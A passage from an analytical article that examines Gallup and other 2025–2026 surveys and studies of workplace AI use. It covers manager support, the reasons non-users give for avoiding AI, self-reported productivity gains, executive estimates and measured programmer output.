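"The rest" includes people who agree, but not strongly, along with those who are neutral or disagree. In the second row, many people in the 44% group may therefore have managers who mildly favor AI, so the difference between active support and opposition could be larger than 34 points.

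The first row probably covers a different set of people. If 55% of those who do not strongly agree are frequent users, and 88% of the others are, the rate for the whole group must be above 55%. But the rates by role suggest an overall rate of around 50%, and it could exceed 55% only if an implausibly large share of employees were leaders. Gallup may have asked the question about fit only of people who had used the tools, since others would find it hard to answer. The 88% therefore does not show that fit matters more than manager support.

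In the February figures, the difference for manager support (34 points) is practically the same as the difference for fit (33 points), though Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of adoption on its tracking page. The relationship between manager support and frequent use also seems to have weakened. Employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI were 2.1 times as likely as others to use it frequently in Kemp's earlier article, 1.8 times in February, and 1.7 times in the figures now on the tracking page. One likely reason is that frequent use has spread among people without such support, which limits how large the ratio can be.

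Makridis finds that employees who say their organization has communicated a clear AI strategy are about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, after allowing for age, education, several other characteristics and their views on other aspects of their workplace.

AI users who report a clear strategy also use AI in more varied ways. They are more likely to use it to automate basic tasks (42% compared with 33%), identify problems (25% compared with 15%) and make predictions (14% compared with 7%).

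### Whether management support increases use

Gallup often describes these relationships as causal. Kemp wrote in the title of his earlier article that manager support "drives" adoption, and in his article on the February survey that support and fit play a critical role in employees' decisions to use AI. Gallup sells management advice, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation.

Active support from managers may well increase AI use. Showing the team what a tool is good for saves them time, and openly approving of it removes the worry that using it will look like cheating. But frequent users may also notice their manager's support more, since they have probably discussed AI with the manager, while colleagues who never use it may not know what the manager thinks. Enthusiastic staff can also persuade a manager to support AI.

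The type of work could also explain part of the link between manager support and AI use. Software teams tend to have many AI users, tools that fit their work, and managers who use AI. Comparing them with hospital or warehouse staff would show a strong link even if managers had no influence on use.

In Gallup's data for the first half of 2026, 48% of employees who said their manager actively supported AI were engaged at work, meaning involved and enthusiastic, compared with 30% of other employees. The support may have made some of them more engaged, but people who already like their manager are probably also more likely to say that the manager supports AI.

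When Makridis considered several aspects of the workplace together, the best predictor of whether employees reported a clear AI strategy was whether they had received meaningful feedback in the past week. He concludes that employees judge their organization's strategy partly by how their managers communicate. Two people at the same company could therefore disagree about whether it has a clear strategy. He calls his analysis of AI use descriptive, and his main estimates do not adjust for industry or occupation.

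Following the same people over time is a stronger test because it removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as a general enthusiasm for technology. Makridis does this for engagement, but not for the link between strategy and frequent use. In his simpler comparison, the relationship between frequent AI use and engagement was 0.21 standard deviations more favorable where employees reported a clear strategy. When he compared the same people at different times, the figure fell by about 70%, to 0.06. The relationship between manager support and AI use would very likely shrink under the same test too, though perhaps not as much.

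Gallup could run a similar test with its existing panel by checking whether people use AI more after moving to a more supportive manager. A better test would be an experiment in which an employer trains a random half of its managers to support AI use, then uses software logs to compare how often the two groups' teams use the tools. Gallup's articles on the series report no such experiment.

Even if manager support accounted for the entire 34-point difference, realistic improvements in support would have a fairly small effect on national use. The four-point rise in support between the first and second quarters of 2026 would have raised frequent use by about 1.4 points in adopting organizations and about 0.6 points across the workforce. Raising the share of employees who strongly agree from 36% to 50% would add nearly five points in adopting organizations and a little over two nationally, about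 as much as frequent use has recently grown in a single quarter.

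## Why some workers with access to AI do not use it

In February 2026, Gallup asked employees who had access to AI through their organization, but used it infrequently or never, why they did not use it more. Kemp gives four reasons for both infrequent users and non-users, and O'Brien and Sanders add two more for non-users.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 points |
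| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 points |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 points |
| Have used AI at work and didn't find it helpful | about 25% | not given | |
| Don't feel prepared to use AI effectively | about 20% | not given | |

A quarter of non-users say they have used AI at work, because Gallup counts former users and people who use AI once a year or less as non-users.

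Some employees also named fear of being replaced as a reason for not using AI. Jones gives no percentage for it in the text, and O'Brien and Sanders write only that it was "less of a reason." If it ranked below every reason in the table, fewer than about one in five non-users named it.

The six shares for non-users add up to about 216%, so respondents could evidently give several reasons, and non-users gave at least two on average. The percentages show how common each reason is, but not which one matters most to each respondent.

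### What sets non-users apart

Non-users were about 1.7 times as likely as infrequent users to say they were ethically opposed to AI, and 1.8 times as likely to doubt that it could help with their work. The two groups differed much less on habit and privacy. Kemp does not give the number of respondents in each group, but at the sizes estimated below, the margin of error on each difference would be about ±4 points, or ±6 if only 10,000 people answered the AI questions. The five-point difference on privacy could therefore be due to chance, but the differences on ethics and usefulness are far too large to be.

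Kemp infers that ethics and usefulness affect whether people start using AI, while privacy and existing habits can also affect how often they use it afterwards. The first part is plausible because someone who thinks AI is unethical or useless has little reason to try it, whereas someone who worries about client data can still ask a chatbot to rephrase an email that contains none.

The evidence for the second part is weaker because Kemp doesn't report how frequent users answered. If 38% of them also worry about privacy, that worry doesn't explain why other people use AI less.

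Part of the 17-point difference on usefulness may be a result of using AI rather than a reason for using it, because employees who try AI and find it useful stop doubting it.

### How many employees decline AI

These figures exclude most non-users because, as far as those employees know, their organization hasn't adopted AI. According to Kemp, 41% of employees said in February that their organization had adopted it. Probably about half of those employees used AI frequently, and the other half, about 20% of all employees, used it infrequently or not at all. Non-users with access therefore make up at most about 20% of employees, and the ethical objectors among them at most about 9% (0.43 × 20.5).

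These limits depend on the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of frequent use in organizations that have adopted AI. If the lowest of those estimates, 46%, were correct, the limits would rise to 22% and just under 10%.

The true shares are lower, because many employees with access use AI occasionally. Kemp doesn't say how many, but figures for other groups in late 2025 allow a rough estimate. In remote-capable jobs, 40% of employees used AI frequently and 26% infrequently, compared with 57% and 20% in the technology industry. Employees with access fall between these two groups in frequent use, so perhaps 20% to 26% of them use AI infrequently. That would leave 24% to 30% who don't use it, or 10% to 12% of all employees.

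The table converts Gallup's percentages into shares of the whole workforce, assuming that 11% of employees are non-users with access.

| Reason | Share of non-users with access | Likely share of all employees | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 5% | 9% |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 5% | 9% |
| Ethically opposed | 43% | 5% | 9% |
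| Don't believe AI can help | 39% | 4% | 8% |
| Used it and didn't find it helpful | about 25% | 3% | 5% |
| Don't feel prepared | about 20% | 2% | 4% |

Jones applies the figures to a much larger group, writing that nearly half of the workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. Half of all employees were non-users in February, so 43% of them would be more than 21% of the workforce, over four times the likely share for each reason. Jones also combines two separate answers. Among non-users with access, 43% gave each answer, so the share who gave at least one could be anywhere from 43% to 86%.

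Non-users without access to AI may have quite different reasons. They probably doubt its usefulness more often, since organizations that haven't adopted AI tend to have less work that suits it. Many of these workers may never have thought about using it.

The number of workers who have access to AI but don't use it may also have changed since February, because more employees worked for organizations that had adopted AI when Gallup ran its August survey.

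### Ethical objections

"Ethically opposed to using AI" could mean, for example, objecting to the electricity that data centers use, to companies training models on writers' work without permission, to replacing colleagues with AI, or to presenting a machine's work as one's own.

O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) collected more detailed answers in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. They surveyed 868 scientists who write programs for their research, and 210 of them explained in their own words why they didn't regularly use generative AI for programming. The most common ethical reasons were AI's effect on the environment and the practices of AI companies, including how they train their models. Few mentioned losing their own skills. The researchers recruited mainly through professional mailing lists and the University of Michigan, so other workers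 may well have different objections.

Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), a June survey of 918 American workers, asked about the environment separately from other ethical concerns. 22% said ethical concerns had made them avoid, delay or limit their use of AI, and 21% said the same of its energy and water use. Some of the workers who cited ethical objections in Gallup's survey would probably have chosen an environmental answer if Gallup had offered one. In Omni Calculator's survey, ethical concerns were more common among Generation Z (34%) than baby boomers (14%), and among women (26%) than men (18%).

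Omni Calculator, a calculator website, used a paid opt-in sample, which may not represent all workers. It also asked everyone the question, including daily AI users, so its percentages should be lower than Gallup's figures for non-users.

Ethical opposition seems to be strongest in creative work. In the Book Industry Study Group's *Resistance and Reservations*, 31% of all individual respondents were ethically opposed to the use of AI. That is several times the roughly 5% of American employees who have access to AI, don't use it and object to it. Publishing staff work with the people whose books and pictures AI companies have used to train their models, so they have a more direct reason to object than, for example, accountants do.

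Most of the professional artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) strongly disliked generative AI and chose not to use it. Some had tried the early models but stopped because the results weren't good enough or because they had learned more about the ethical problems. Artists who refused to use AI still encountered it in their work. One 3D artist who never generates images said clients send AI-generated ones as a starting point.

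Ethical opposition doesn't always stop workers from using AI. Among workers with access who use it only a few times a month or a few times a year, a quarter say they are ethically opposed to it. Some may object only to certain uses, such as generating pictures. Others may feel they have little choice, since 22% of Omni Calculator's respondents had official AI tools that their employer expected them to use.

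Some objectors probably also use AI without realizing it. Lydia Saad of Gallup gave HR Brew (2025) the example of Google's search results.

### Privacy, security and compliance

Gallup's answer combines worries about privacy, security and breaking rules, which an employer would have to deal with in different ways. A nurse may not want a technology company to see her patients' details, and an engineer may fear that a product design will leak. Either may also fear breaking a law or a company rule, even if the data would be safe.

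Workers who explained their choices to Omni Calculator mostly cited concerns about particular kinds of data. Some refuse to enter financial, medical or confidential client information into AI tools. This helps explain why infrequent users mention privacy almost as often as non-users. A payroll clerk may feel able to share almost none of her work with a chatbot, while a marketing writer with the same worry can use one for most of his.

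Total bans appear to be uncommon. Only 4% of Omni Calculator's respondents said their workplace banned AI, and another 4% said their workplace discouraged it. Bans should be even rarer among Gallup's non-users with access, because their employers provide the tools. These workers' concern is more likely to come from rules about specific data, or from their own judgment that an approved tool isn't safe enough. Gallup's published percentages don't separate these two reasons or show whether people had a particular leak in mind.

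In Kemp's earlier article on manager support, 15% of employees named legal or privacy risks as the greatest barrier to AI adoption in their workplace, and 16% named an unclear use case.

Privacy also ranks high outside work. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), based on the survey that overlapped with Gallup's, 54% of adults who never use chatbots said concern about how their personal information will be used was a major reason, and another 24% said it was a minor one. At work, the data often belong to a customer or the employer, so an employee who doesn't mind sharing her own details may still have no right to share that data.

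### Doubts about usefulness

Before February, Gallup had found that workers' most common reason for not using AI was that they didn't believe it could help with their work. In Kemp's earlier article, 44% of non-users gave this as their main reason. Another 16% said they had no access, 11% didn't want to change how they did their job, 10% didn't know how to use the tools, and 8% felt unsafe using them. In his January 2026 article, Kemp still called lack of usefulness the most common barrier, but in February it came fourth, at 39%.

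This doesn't mean workers have become convinced AI is useful. The earlier question went to all non-users and asked for one main reason, while the February question went only to people with access and allowed several. Kemp also reports no ethical reasons among the earlier survey's answers. If Gallup didn't offer one, people whose main objection was ethical could only choose a practical reason or "some other reason", which 10% of respondents chose.

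A perceived lack of usefulness may well still be the most common main reason workers with access to AI don't use it. In the earlier survey, 44% of non-users gave this as their main reason, and 16% mainly lacked access. Excluding those who mainly lacked access, the share is about 52% (44 ÷ 84). The February figures don't contradict this, because they don't rank each person's reasons.

Some workers who doubt that AI can help with their jobs are surely right. Kemp notes that current generative AI is less relevant to some occupations than to others, and a cleaner can probably judge better than Gallup whether a chatbot would be useful for cleaning. But some people find uses for AI in unlikely jobs. Retail had the lowest AI use of the industries Gallup reported in late 2025, yet the Philadelphia Inquirer describes Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old in the electrical department of a Florida Home Depot,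 who uses it about once an hour. He consults an AI assistant on his own phone to answer customers' questions about products he doesn't know well.

Many non-users who doubt that AI can help don't seem to base that view on experience at work. Among workers who have access to AI but don't use it, 39% didn't believe it could help, while about 25% said they had used it at work and found it unhelpful. Even if everyone who found it unhelpful was also a doubter, more than a third of the doubters (14 of the 39 percentage points) would not have reported an unsuccessful attempt.

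In early 2025, Gallup found that 68% of employees who had used AI to interact with customers said it had a positive effect on those interactions, while only 13% of those who hadn't believed it would. Gallup sees this as a reason for leaders to help employees find value in AI, but the two groups may also have had different kinds of customers. A company is more likely to use AI for parcel tracking than for funeral arrangements, and employees in both businesses could be right about how AI would affect their own customer interactions.

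Using AI can also make people more skeptical of it. Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Louisiana whom O'Brien and Sanders interviewed, uses ChatGPT to make her letters and emails more diplomatic. She has also tried AI for legal research but found that even tools built for lawyers tend to make things up. She worries that lawyers who were already bad at finding relevant cases will be just as bad at using AI, and that judges will sanction them for false citations.

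Gallup would count Bloch as a user, although she distrusts AI for a central part of her job. The reasons that Kemp and O'Brien and Sanders report don't include distrust of AI's accuracy, so workers who share her experience may have said that AI wasn't helpful or that they preferred their own way of working. Other surveys suggest that such distrust is common. Among the adults in Pew's survey who never use chatbots, 45% called it a major reason, and 33% of Omni Calculator's respondents said it had made them avoid or limit AI at work. In the Omni Calculator survey, 29% mentioned the time they spent fixing AI's output, and the two groups may overlap.

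### What "preference" covers

The most common reason workers gave was that they prefer their present way of working. This is the least informative reason, because almost anyone who chooses not to use available AI prefers in some sense to work without it, whatever the underlying cause.

Thuy Pisone, the contract administrator in Maryland, prefers to make her PowerPoint slides herself because she is good at it. Colleagues told her that AI could put them together, but she told O'Brien and Sanders, "I don't need help because it took me time to hone up my skill." She does use AI for other tasks.

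Omni Calculator's results suggest that Pisone's attitude is common. Respondents' top reason for limiting their use of AI was pride in doing the work themselves, at 39%. When asked about the last time they had skipped using AI, many wrote that they wanted their messages, especially sensitive ones, to sound like them. Others said the task was too simple to be worth writing a prompt and checking the result, or that they wanted to keep their skills sharp. An employee could describe any of these reasons to Gallup as a preference for working the way they do now, although saving time on a simple task has little to do with pride.

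Workers who limit their use of AI out of pride don't necessarily use it less than others do. In Omni Calculator's survey, senior leaders were the most likely to use AI daily (49%), to name pride as a reason for limiting it (53%), and to have done a task by hand when they could have used AI (56%). Frequent users have more occasions to decide against using it.

Surveys that count workers who have skipped AI at least once do not measure how many never use it. *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, in which more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. Someone who used AI on 20 tasks that month and skipped it on one would be among the 54%.

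Habit seems to be a common reason but seldom the main one. In February, 46% of non-users with access said they preferred their current way of working, but in the earlier survey only 11% of all non-users gave resistance to change as their main reason. The wording probably explains some of the difference, since few people like to describe themselves as resisting change. The remaining difference suggests that many who cited this preference in February also had a more specific objection.

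### Surveys with different results

At least one survey has found that fear of job loss is a major reason, although others find it a minor one. *47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail* (Blake, 2026) reports on a survey of 11,838 workers in 40 countries by Gartner, a research and consulting company. Among workers whose employers expected them to use AI, 47% were actively resisting it, mainly because they feared for their jobs.

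The two surveys cover different people. Employees whose company insists on AI have more reason to suspect that their employer plans to cut staff than those who just have a chatbot available. "Resisting" could also include people who use AI under protest, and Blake doesn't define the term in the summary. For American employees, Gallup's result is more convincing, partly because Gallup finds that fear of displacement is associated with frequent use. If fear were the main reason people avoided AI, one would expect it to be associated with less use.

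Another explanation, from Merchant (2026) in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, is that whether people like AI at work depends mainly on how much power they have. He cites an analysis of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, which found that the people who wrote about AI most positively were overwhelmingly in leadership roles. This fits Gallup's finding that leaders use AI most. A leader can usually choose when to use it, while a claims adjuster may have to follow whatever system the company buys. But the reviews come only from people who chose to write them. Leaders' jobs also suit AI better, so it is hard to tell whether leaders like it because they have more power or because they find it more useful.

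Lack of skill comes higher in some studies than in Gallup's. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), it shared first place with lack of time:

| Reason for not using generative AI | Share of software engineers who didn't use it |
|---|---|
| Lack of skills or time | 23% |
| No need for it in their current work | 21% |
| Not good enough, including distrust of its output | 19% |
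| Security concerns | 13% |
| Regulation or company policy | 10% |
| Unaware of the tools or what they could do | 10% |

Only 38 engineers answered, so each share could easily be off by ten points, and the order of the top three means little. Still, even in this highly technical job, some said they lacked the skills or the time to learn.

An Italian study, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), divides people who don't use chatbots into two groups. About 60% had decided against using them, either by preference or because they saw no use for them. The other 40% didn't know that chatbots existed or couldn't use them. Of this second group, 70% said they might start if they had help understanding and using chatbots. Of those who had decided against chatbots, 32% had no interest in ever using one.

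Gallup's figure of about 20% who feel unprepared is lower, as expected among employees whose organizations provide AI. The Italian results suggest that training could lead many of those who feel unprepared to start using AI, but would have much less effect on people who object to AI or see no use for it.

### Whether non-users change their minds

In Pew's survey, 67% of adults who never used chatbots thought they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months, 16% thought it somewhat likely, and 5% thought it very or extremely likely.

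Workers in Gallup's panel changed their AI use more than those intentions suggest. In Makridis's data, 16% of non-users had become occasional users by the next survey they answered, and another 8% had become frequent users. Across all pairs of consecutive surveys, 13.5% of workers started using AI and 5.5% stopped.

The two sources aren't fully comparable. Pew's non-users include many retired people, who have no employer to encourage them, and some of the changes in Gallup's panel reflect inconsistent answers. Makridis also includes workers whose employers had only just introduced AI. His figures show that non-use is often temporary, but they don't measure how often people who had access and decided against AI later changed their minds. An employee who was waiting for a license will probably start using AI soon after getting one, but one who objects to how companies train their models has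 no such reason to start.

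## What users say they gain, and what other measures show

In February, 65% of employees whose organizations had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity and efficiency, and 16% called the effect extremely positive, as Kemp reports. Fewer than one in ten reported a negative effect, so at least a quarter saw no effect or gave no opinion. Only about one in ten strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organization.

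The 65% amounts to about 27% of all employees, and the 16% to about 7%.

### Who counts in the 65%

Kemp specifies that the 65% covers employees in these organizations "regardless of how often they personally use AI." Some coverage misidentifies this group. The headline of *Study*, a Tech.co article by Cawley (2026), gives the 65% as a share of all US workers. *AI at Work, Quantified*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the result to workers who used AI. Gallup itself sometimes omits the qualification, as on its tracking page, which states that "two in three employees" say AI has improved their productivity.

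Some non-users probably said that AI had made them more productive, unless Gallup left out people who had no basis for an answer. By the earlier estimate, 24% to 30% of employees in AI-adopting organizations didn't use AI in February. If all of them had reported no effect, 86% to 93% of users would have had to report a positive one to produce the overall result. In the May survey, only people who used AI for seven or more purposes were that positive. A non-user could sincerely report a benefit, for example because a colleague now sends over reports sooner.

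Among employees who use AI at least a few times a year, Gallup found that 21% of leaders and 13% of individual contributors called its effect on their productivity extremely positive. More frequent use by leaders explains little of this difference. In late 2025, about 64% of the leaders who used AI used it frequently, compared with about 58% of the individual contributors who used it. Leaders may get more out of AI because they do more writing and planning, as Kemp suggests. They may also be more inclined to praise a technology they chose for the organization.

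Healthcare workers and people in technical and professional roles also reported larger gains than other users. Users in service jobs and office support were more likely to report little effect or a negative one. Few receptionists and medical secretaries use generative AI, and this result suggests that many of the non-users are right about its limits in their work.

### What the May and November surveys add

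In May, Gallup again found that 65% of employees in AI-adopting organizations reported a positive effect, and 17% reported an extremely positive one. Employees in these organizations had grown from 41% to 47% of the workforce, so the share of all employees reporting a positive effect rose from about 27% to 31%. The share who strongly agreed that AI had transformed work in their organization rose from about 10% to 14%.

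Gallup also asked AI users what they used it for. The table shows how common some of these uses were, and how many of the people reporting each one said AI had a positive effect on their productivity.

| Purpose | Share of AI users | Report a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 51% | 68% |
| Search or research | 49% | 65% |
| General assistance or problem-solving | 39% | not given |
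| Data science or analytics | 18% | 75% |
| Presentations | 17% | 76% |
| Coding assistance | 16% | 77% |
| Automation | 16% | 77% |

The less common uses have higher ratings, which Kemp takes as a sign that AI helps most with specific tasks. But the question was about AI's overall effect on a person's productivity, and someone who uses AI for coding, email and research counts in all three groups. People who use AI for coding or automation tend to be frequent users, and frequent users use it for more things. The 77% for coding may therefore partly reflect these people's other uses of AI.

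The number of purposes makes a much larger difference than the type:

| Number of purposes | Report a positive effect |
|---|---|
| One or two | 45% |
| Three or four | 66% |
| Five or six | 78% |
| Seven or more | 90% |

Kemp warns that this doesn't prove that adding more uses would raise productivity. People who find AI helpful look for more ways to use it, so the gain may come first. Some jobs also suit AI better than others. A market analyst can use it for seven purposes and benefit from most of them, while a bus driver may find only one use and get little from it. The percentages also don't measure the size of the gain, since an employee who saves ten minutes a week and one who saves ten hours can both report a positive effect.

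The same problem affects the finding that frequent users report larger gains than infrequent users. Gallup asks each employee about use and gains at the same time, and only a randomized experiment could show whether more use causes larger gains.

According to Kemp, Gallup reported in November that frequent users said they spent less time searching for information and writing after they began using AI, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. In the job quality study that Jones describes, AI users also report gains in speed and creativity, but more of them have good jobs to begin with.

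### How much time workers say they save

The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers how much time generative AI saves them, which is more useful than asking for a rating. Their answers in May 2026 implied that it saved 2.2% of all work hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* That is about 53 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week (0.022 × 40 × 60).

The 2.2% average includes workers who saved no time because they didn't use AI. 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. If they worked the same hours as everyone else, they saved an average of about 5.6% of their time (2.2 ÷ 39.2), or two and a quarter hours in a 40-hour week.

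| | Start of the series | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Hours saved as a share of users' work hours | 5.7% | 5.6% |

The series on use starts in the third quarter of 2024, and the other two cover roughly the same period. The last row is calculated from the first and third.

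The total time saved grew by more than a third, but the time saved per user did not grow. This is surprising because AI models improved a great deal over those two years. Early users may have learned to save more time while newcomers, who save less, pulled the average down. Or most people may still use AI for the same quick tasks as before.

A larger survey found that the savings are unevenly spread. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 workers in the summer of 2026. A third of all workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

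These answers imply a higher average than the Real-Time Population Survey's. If everyone in the 9% saved exactly eight hours and the other 24% exactly one, the average would be 58 minutes per worker. The reported average must be higher, since many of these workers reported more than the minimum. Lazer and colleagues used an opt-in online sample, which may contain too many enthusiastic users. Few people time themselves with and without AI, so respondents' estimates in either survey could be wrong by several hours.

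Lazer and colleagues found that three in four workers in information and technology saved at least an hour a week with AI, compared with 26% in healthcare and social assistance. Gallup found that healthcare workers report some of the largest gains. Both can be true because Gallup compared only AI users, while Lazer and colleagues counted all workers, and most healthcare workers don't use AI.

### What executives report

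Executives report much smaller effects on their companies. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 of them how AI had changed their company's sales per employee over the previous three years. On average across the four countries, 89% said it had made no difference.

The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a negative effect of more than 5% to a positive effect of more than 5%. To estimate an average, the researchers counted a large effect as 7.5%, a small one as 2.5% and no effect as zero. They also put the questions about the past and the next three years to about 3,000 US employees.

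| Respondents | No effect over the past three years | Average effect over the past three years | Expected effect over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, United States | 91% | +0.24% | +2.25% |
| Executives, Britain | 89% | +0.29% | +1.86% |
| Executives, Germany | 91% | +0.24% | +0.87% |
| Executives, Australia | 79% | +0.49% | +0.92% |
| Executives, all four countries | 89% | +0.29% | +1.44% |
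| Employees, United States | not given | +0.49% | +0.92% |

Firms that don't use AI explain only part of this result. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI and 11% reported some effect on productivity, so at most about one in six firms using AI reported an effect.

US employees' average estimate of AI's effect on their employer's sales per worker was twice that of US executives, but still under half a percent. Employees therefore seem modest about AI's effects on this measure. Much of the contrast between Gallup's 65% and the executives' 89% must come from asking about different things. An accountant may know that AI helps her finish the monthly accounts sooner, and also know that the company sells no more because of it.

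The executives' answers are also imprecise. Sales per employee depend on prices, customers and competitors, and few finance directors could detect an AI effect of half a percent. Many of those who answered "no effect" may have meant that they couldn't see one. The averages also depend on the values the researchers assigned. If the typical small effect was 1% rather than the assigned 2.5%, the true averages would be lower.

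### What happened to programmers' output

Programming leaves detailed records, so researchers can measure output without asking anyone how productive they feel. Two 2026 studies measured output this way, one at a single company and the other across GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

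The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Developers produced an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate AI's effect from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more.

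This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% gain could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate the effect when it grows over time.

Engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet such a target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. But the company was unusually favorable to AI because it paid for the tools without limits. The researchers regard their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, and they did not measure what the additional code was worth.

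The second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracks code further along its path to the customer, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

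| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Developers saved 180% more sets of code changes but released only 30% more finished versions of their software. Demirer told MIT Sloan that he hears of day-long tasks now taking minutes. Such stories can be true of writing code but still greatly overstate the increase in finished software.

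The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The marketplaces don't cover software that companies write for themselves, and the results for that software could be better.

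Estimates of the gain vary widely even within programming. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, analyzed more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimated that AI increased code contributions by only 3.6%, and found that experienced developers benefited most. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects for less active developers, while He and colleagues found similar gains among junior and senior engineers. The *Science* study appeared in January, so it does not cover the newest tools, and gains from AI coding have probably grown since.

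### Why the gains look smaller at company level

Part of the gap arises because some employees' gains are averaged over the whole workforce. If each of the 27% of employees who reported a gain in February had produced 1% more, output per employee across the workforce would have risen by 0.27%, close to what US executives reported. A majority of employees in AI-adopting organizations can therefore be right that AI helps them, even if their employers notice little change.

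When executives were surveyed, workers were reporting time savings from AI of between 1.6% and 2.2% of all work hours. If workers had turned all of that time into sales, productivity would have risen by about 2%, but US executives reported roughly an eighth of that increase.

Some workers probably overestimate how much time AI saves them. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which code completion tools had little or no measurable effect, although developers thought well of them, and a trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 51% of workers who used AI at least monthly said it was making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10% of other workers. Many workers in the two groups do different jobs, but the 41-point gap suggests that enthusiasm plays a part. Overestimation can't fully explain the reported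 gains, because other randomized trials found that programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI.

Workers may also save time without producing more. They can take a break, go home earlier or put more care into the same report, and none of these will quickly raise sales. In a poll commissioned by Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, only 26% of AI users put the time they saved into additional tasks, according to EconoTimes, but 46% said they had been expected to handle more work since they began using AI. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers said their employer now expected more from them where almost everyone at the workplace used AI, compared with 25% where only a few people did.

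The best evidence is for bottlenecks later in the work. When AI speeds up one stage, the next can limit the result, as happened at the software company. Pull requests per reviewer doubled there, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company coped largely by having AI do more of the reviewing. Developers later had to undo about the same share of pull requests as before, so quality did not obviously suffer.

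Demirer and colleagues express the strength of such bottlenecks as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. Their estimate for AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, which is fairly close to that. In a simplified version of their model, with both inputs weighted equally and human work held constant, output is

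Y = (½X⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code compared with before. Twice as much code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. No amount of code could raise it further than about 26%, because the human stages set the limit. The equal weights are only an example, but they give a result similar to the measured 30% rise in releases.

Other office work has bottlenecks too. A sales team that drafts contracts twice as fast may still wait a week for the legal department. But none of these studies measured output at each stage of work outside software, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

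Kemp's explanation is that many organizations have not yet fundamentally redesigned their work around AI. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* similarly describes the benefits as concentrated in individual tasks. This is consistent with the low share of employees who see their organization as transformed and with the frequent users whose collaboration hasn't changed. Kemp and colleagues cite research showing that investment in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where companies also reorganized their work.

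Gallup's evidence for this explanation is weaker than the history because it relies on employees' impressions. According to the tracking page, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI are 8.7 times as likely as others to strongly agree that AI has transformed work. Combined with the other May figures, this implies that about 32% of the first group strongly agree that work has been transformed, compared with 4% of the rest. Such a large difference within similar organizations probably reflects who tends to choose "strongly agree" as much as how work has changed.

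The gains may also take time to appear. At the software company, output doubled only after developers had used AI for about nine months, and the executives expect AI's effect over the next three years to be about five times what they have seen so far. The Real-Time Population Survey offers less support for this explanation, because the time saved per user hasn't grown since 2024. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. If delay is the main reason for the gap, fewer executives should report "no effect" in each round, even if Gallup's figure for employees stays at 65%.

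## Fear of losing one's job to AI

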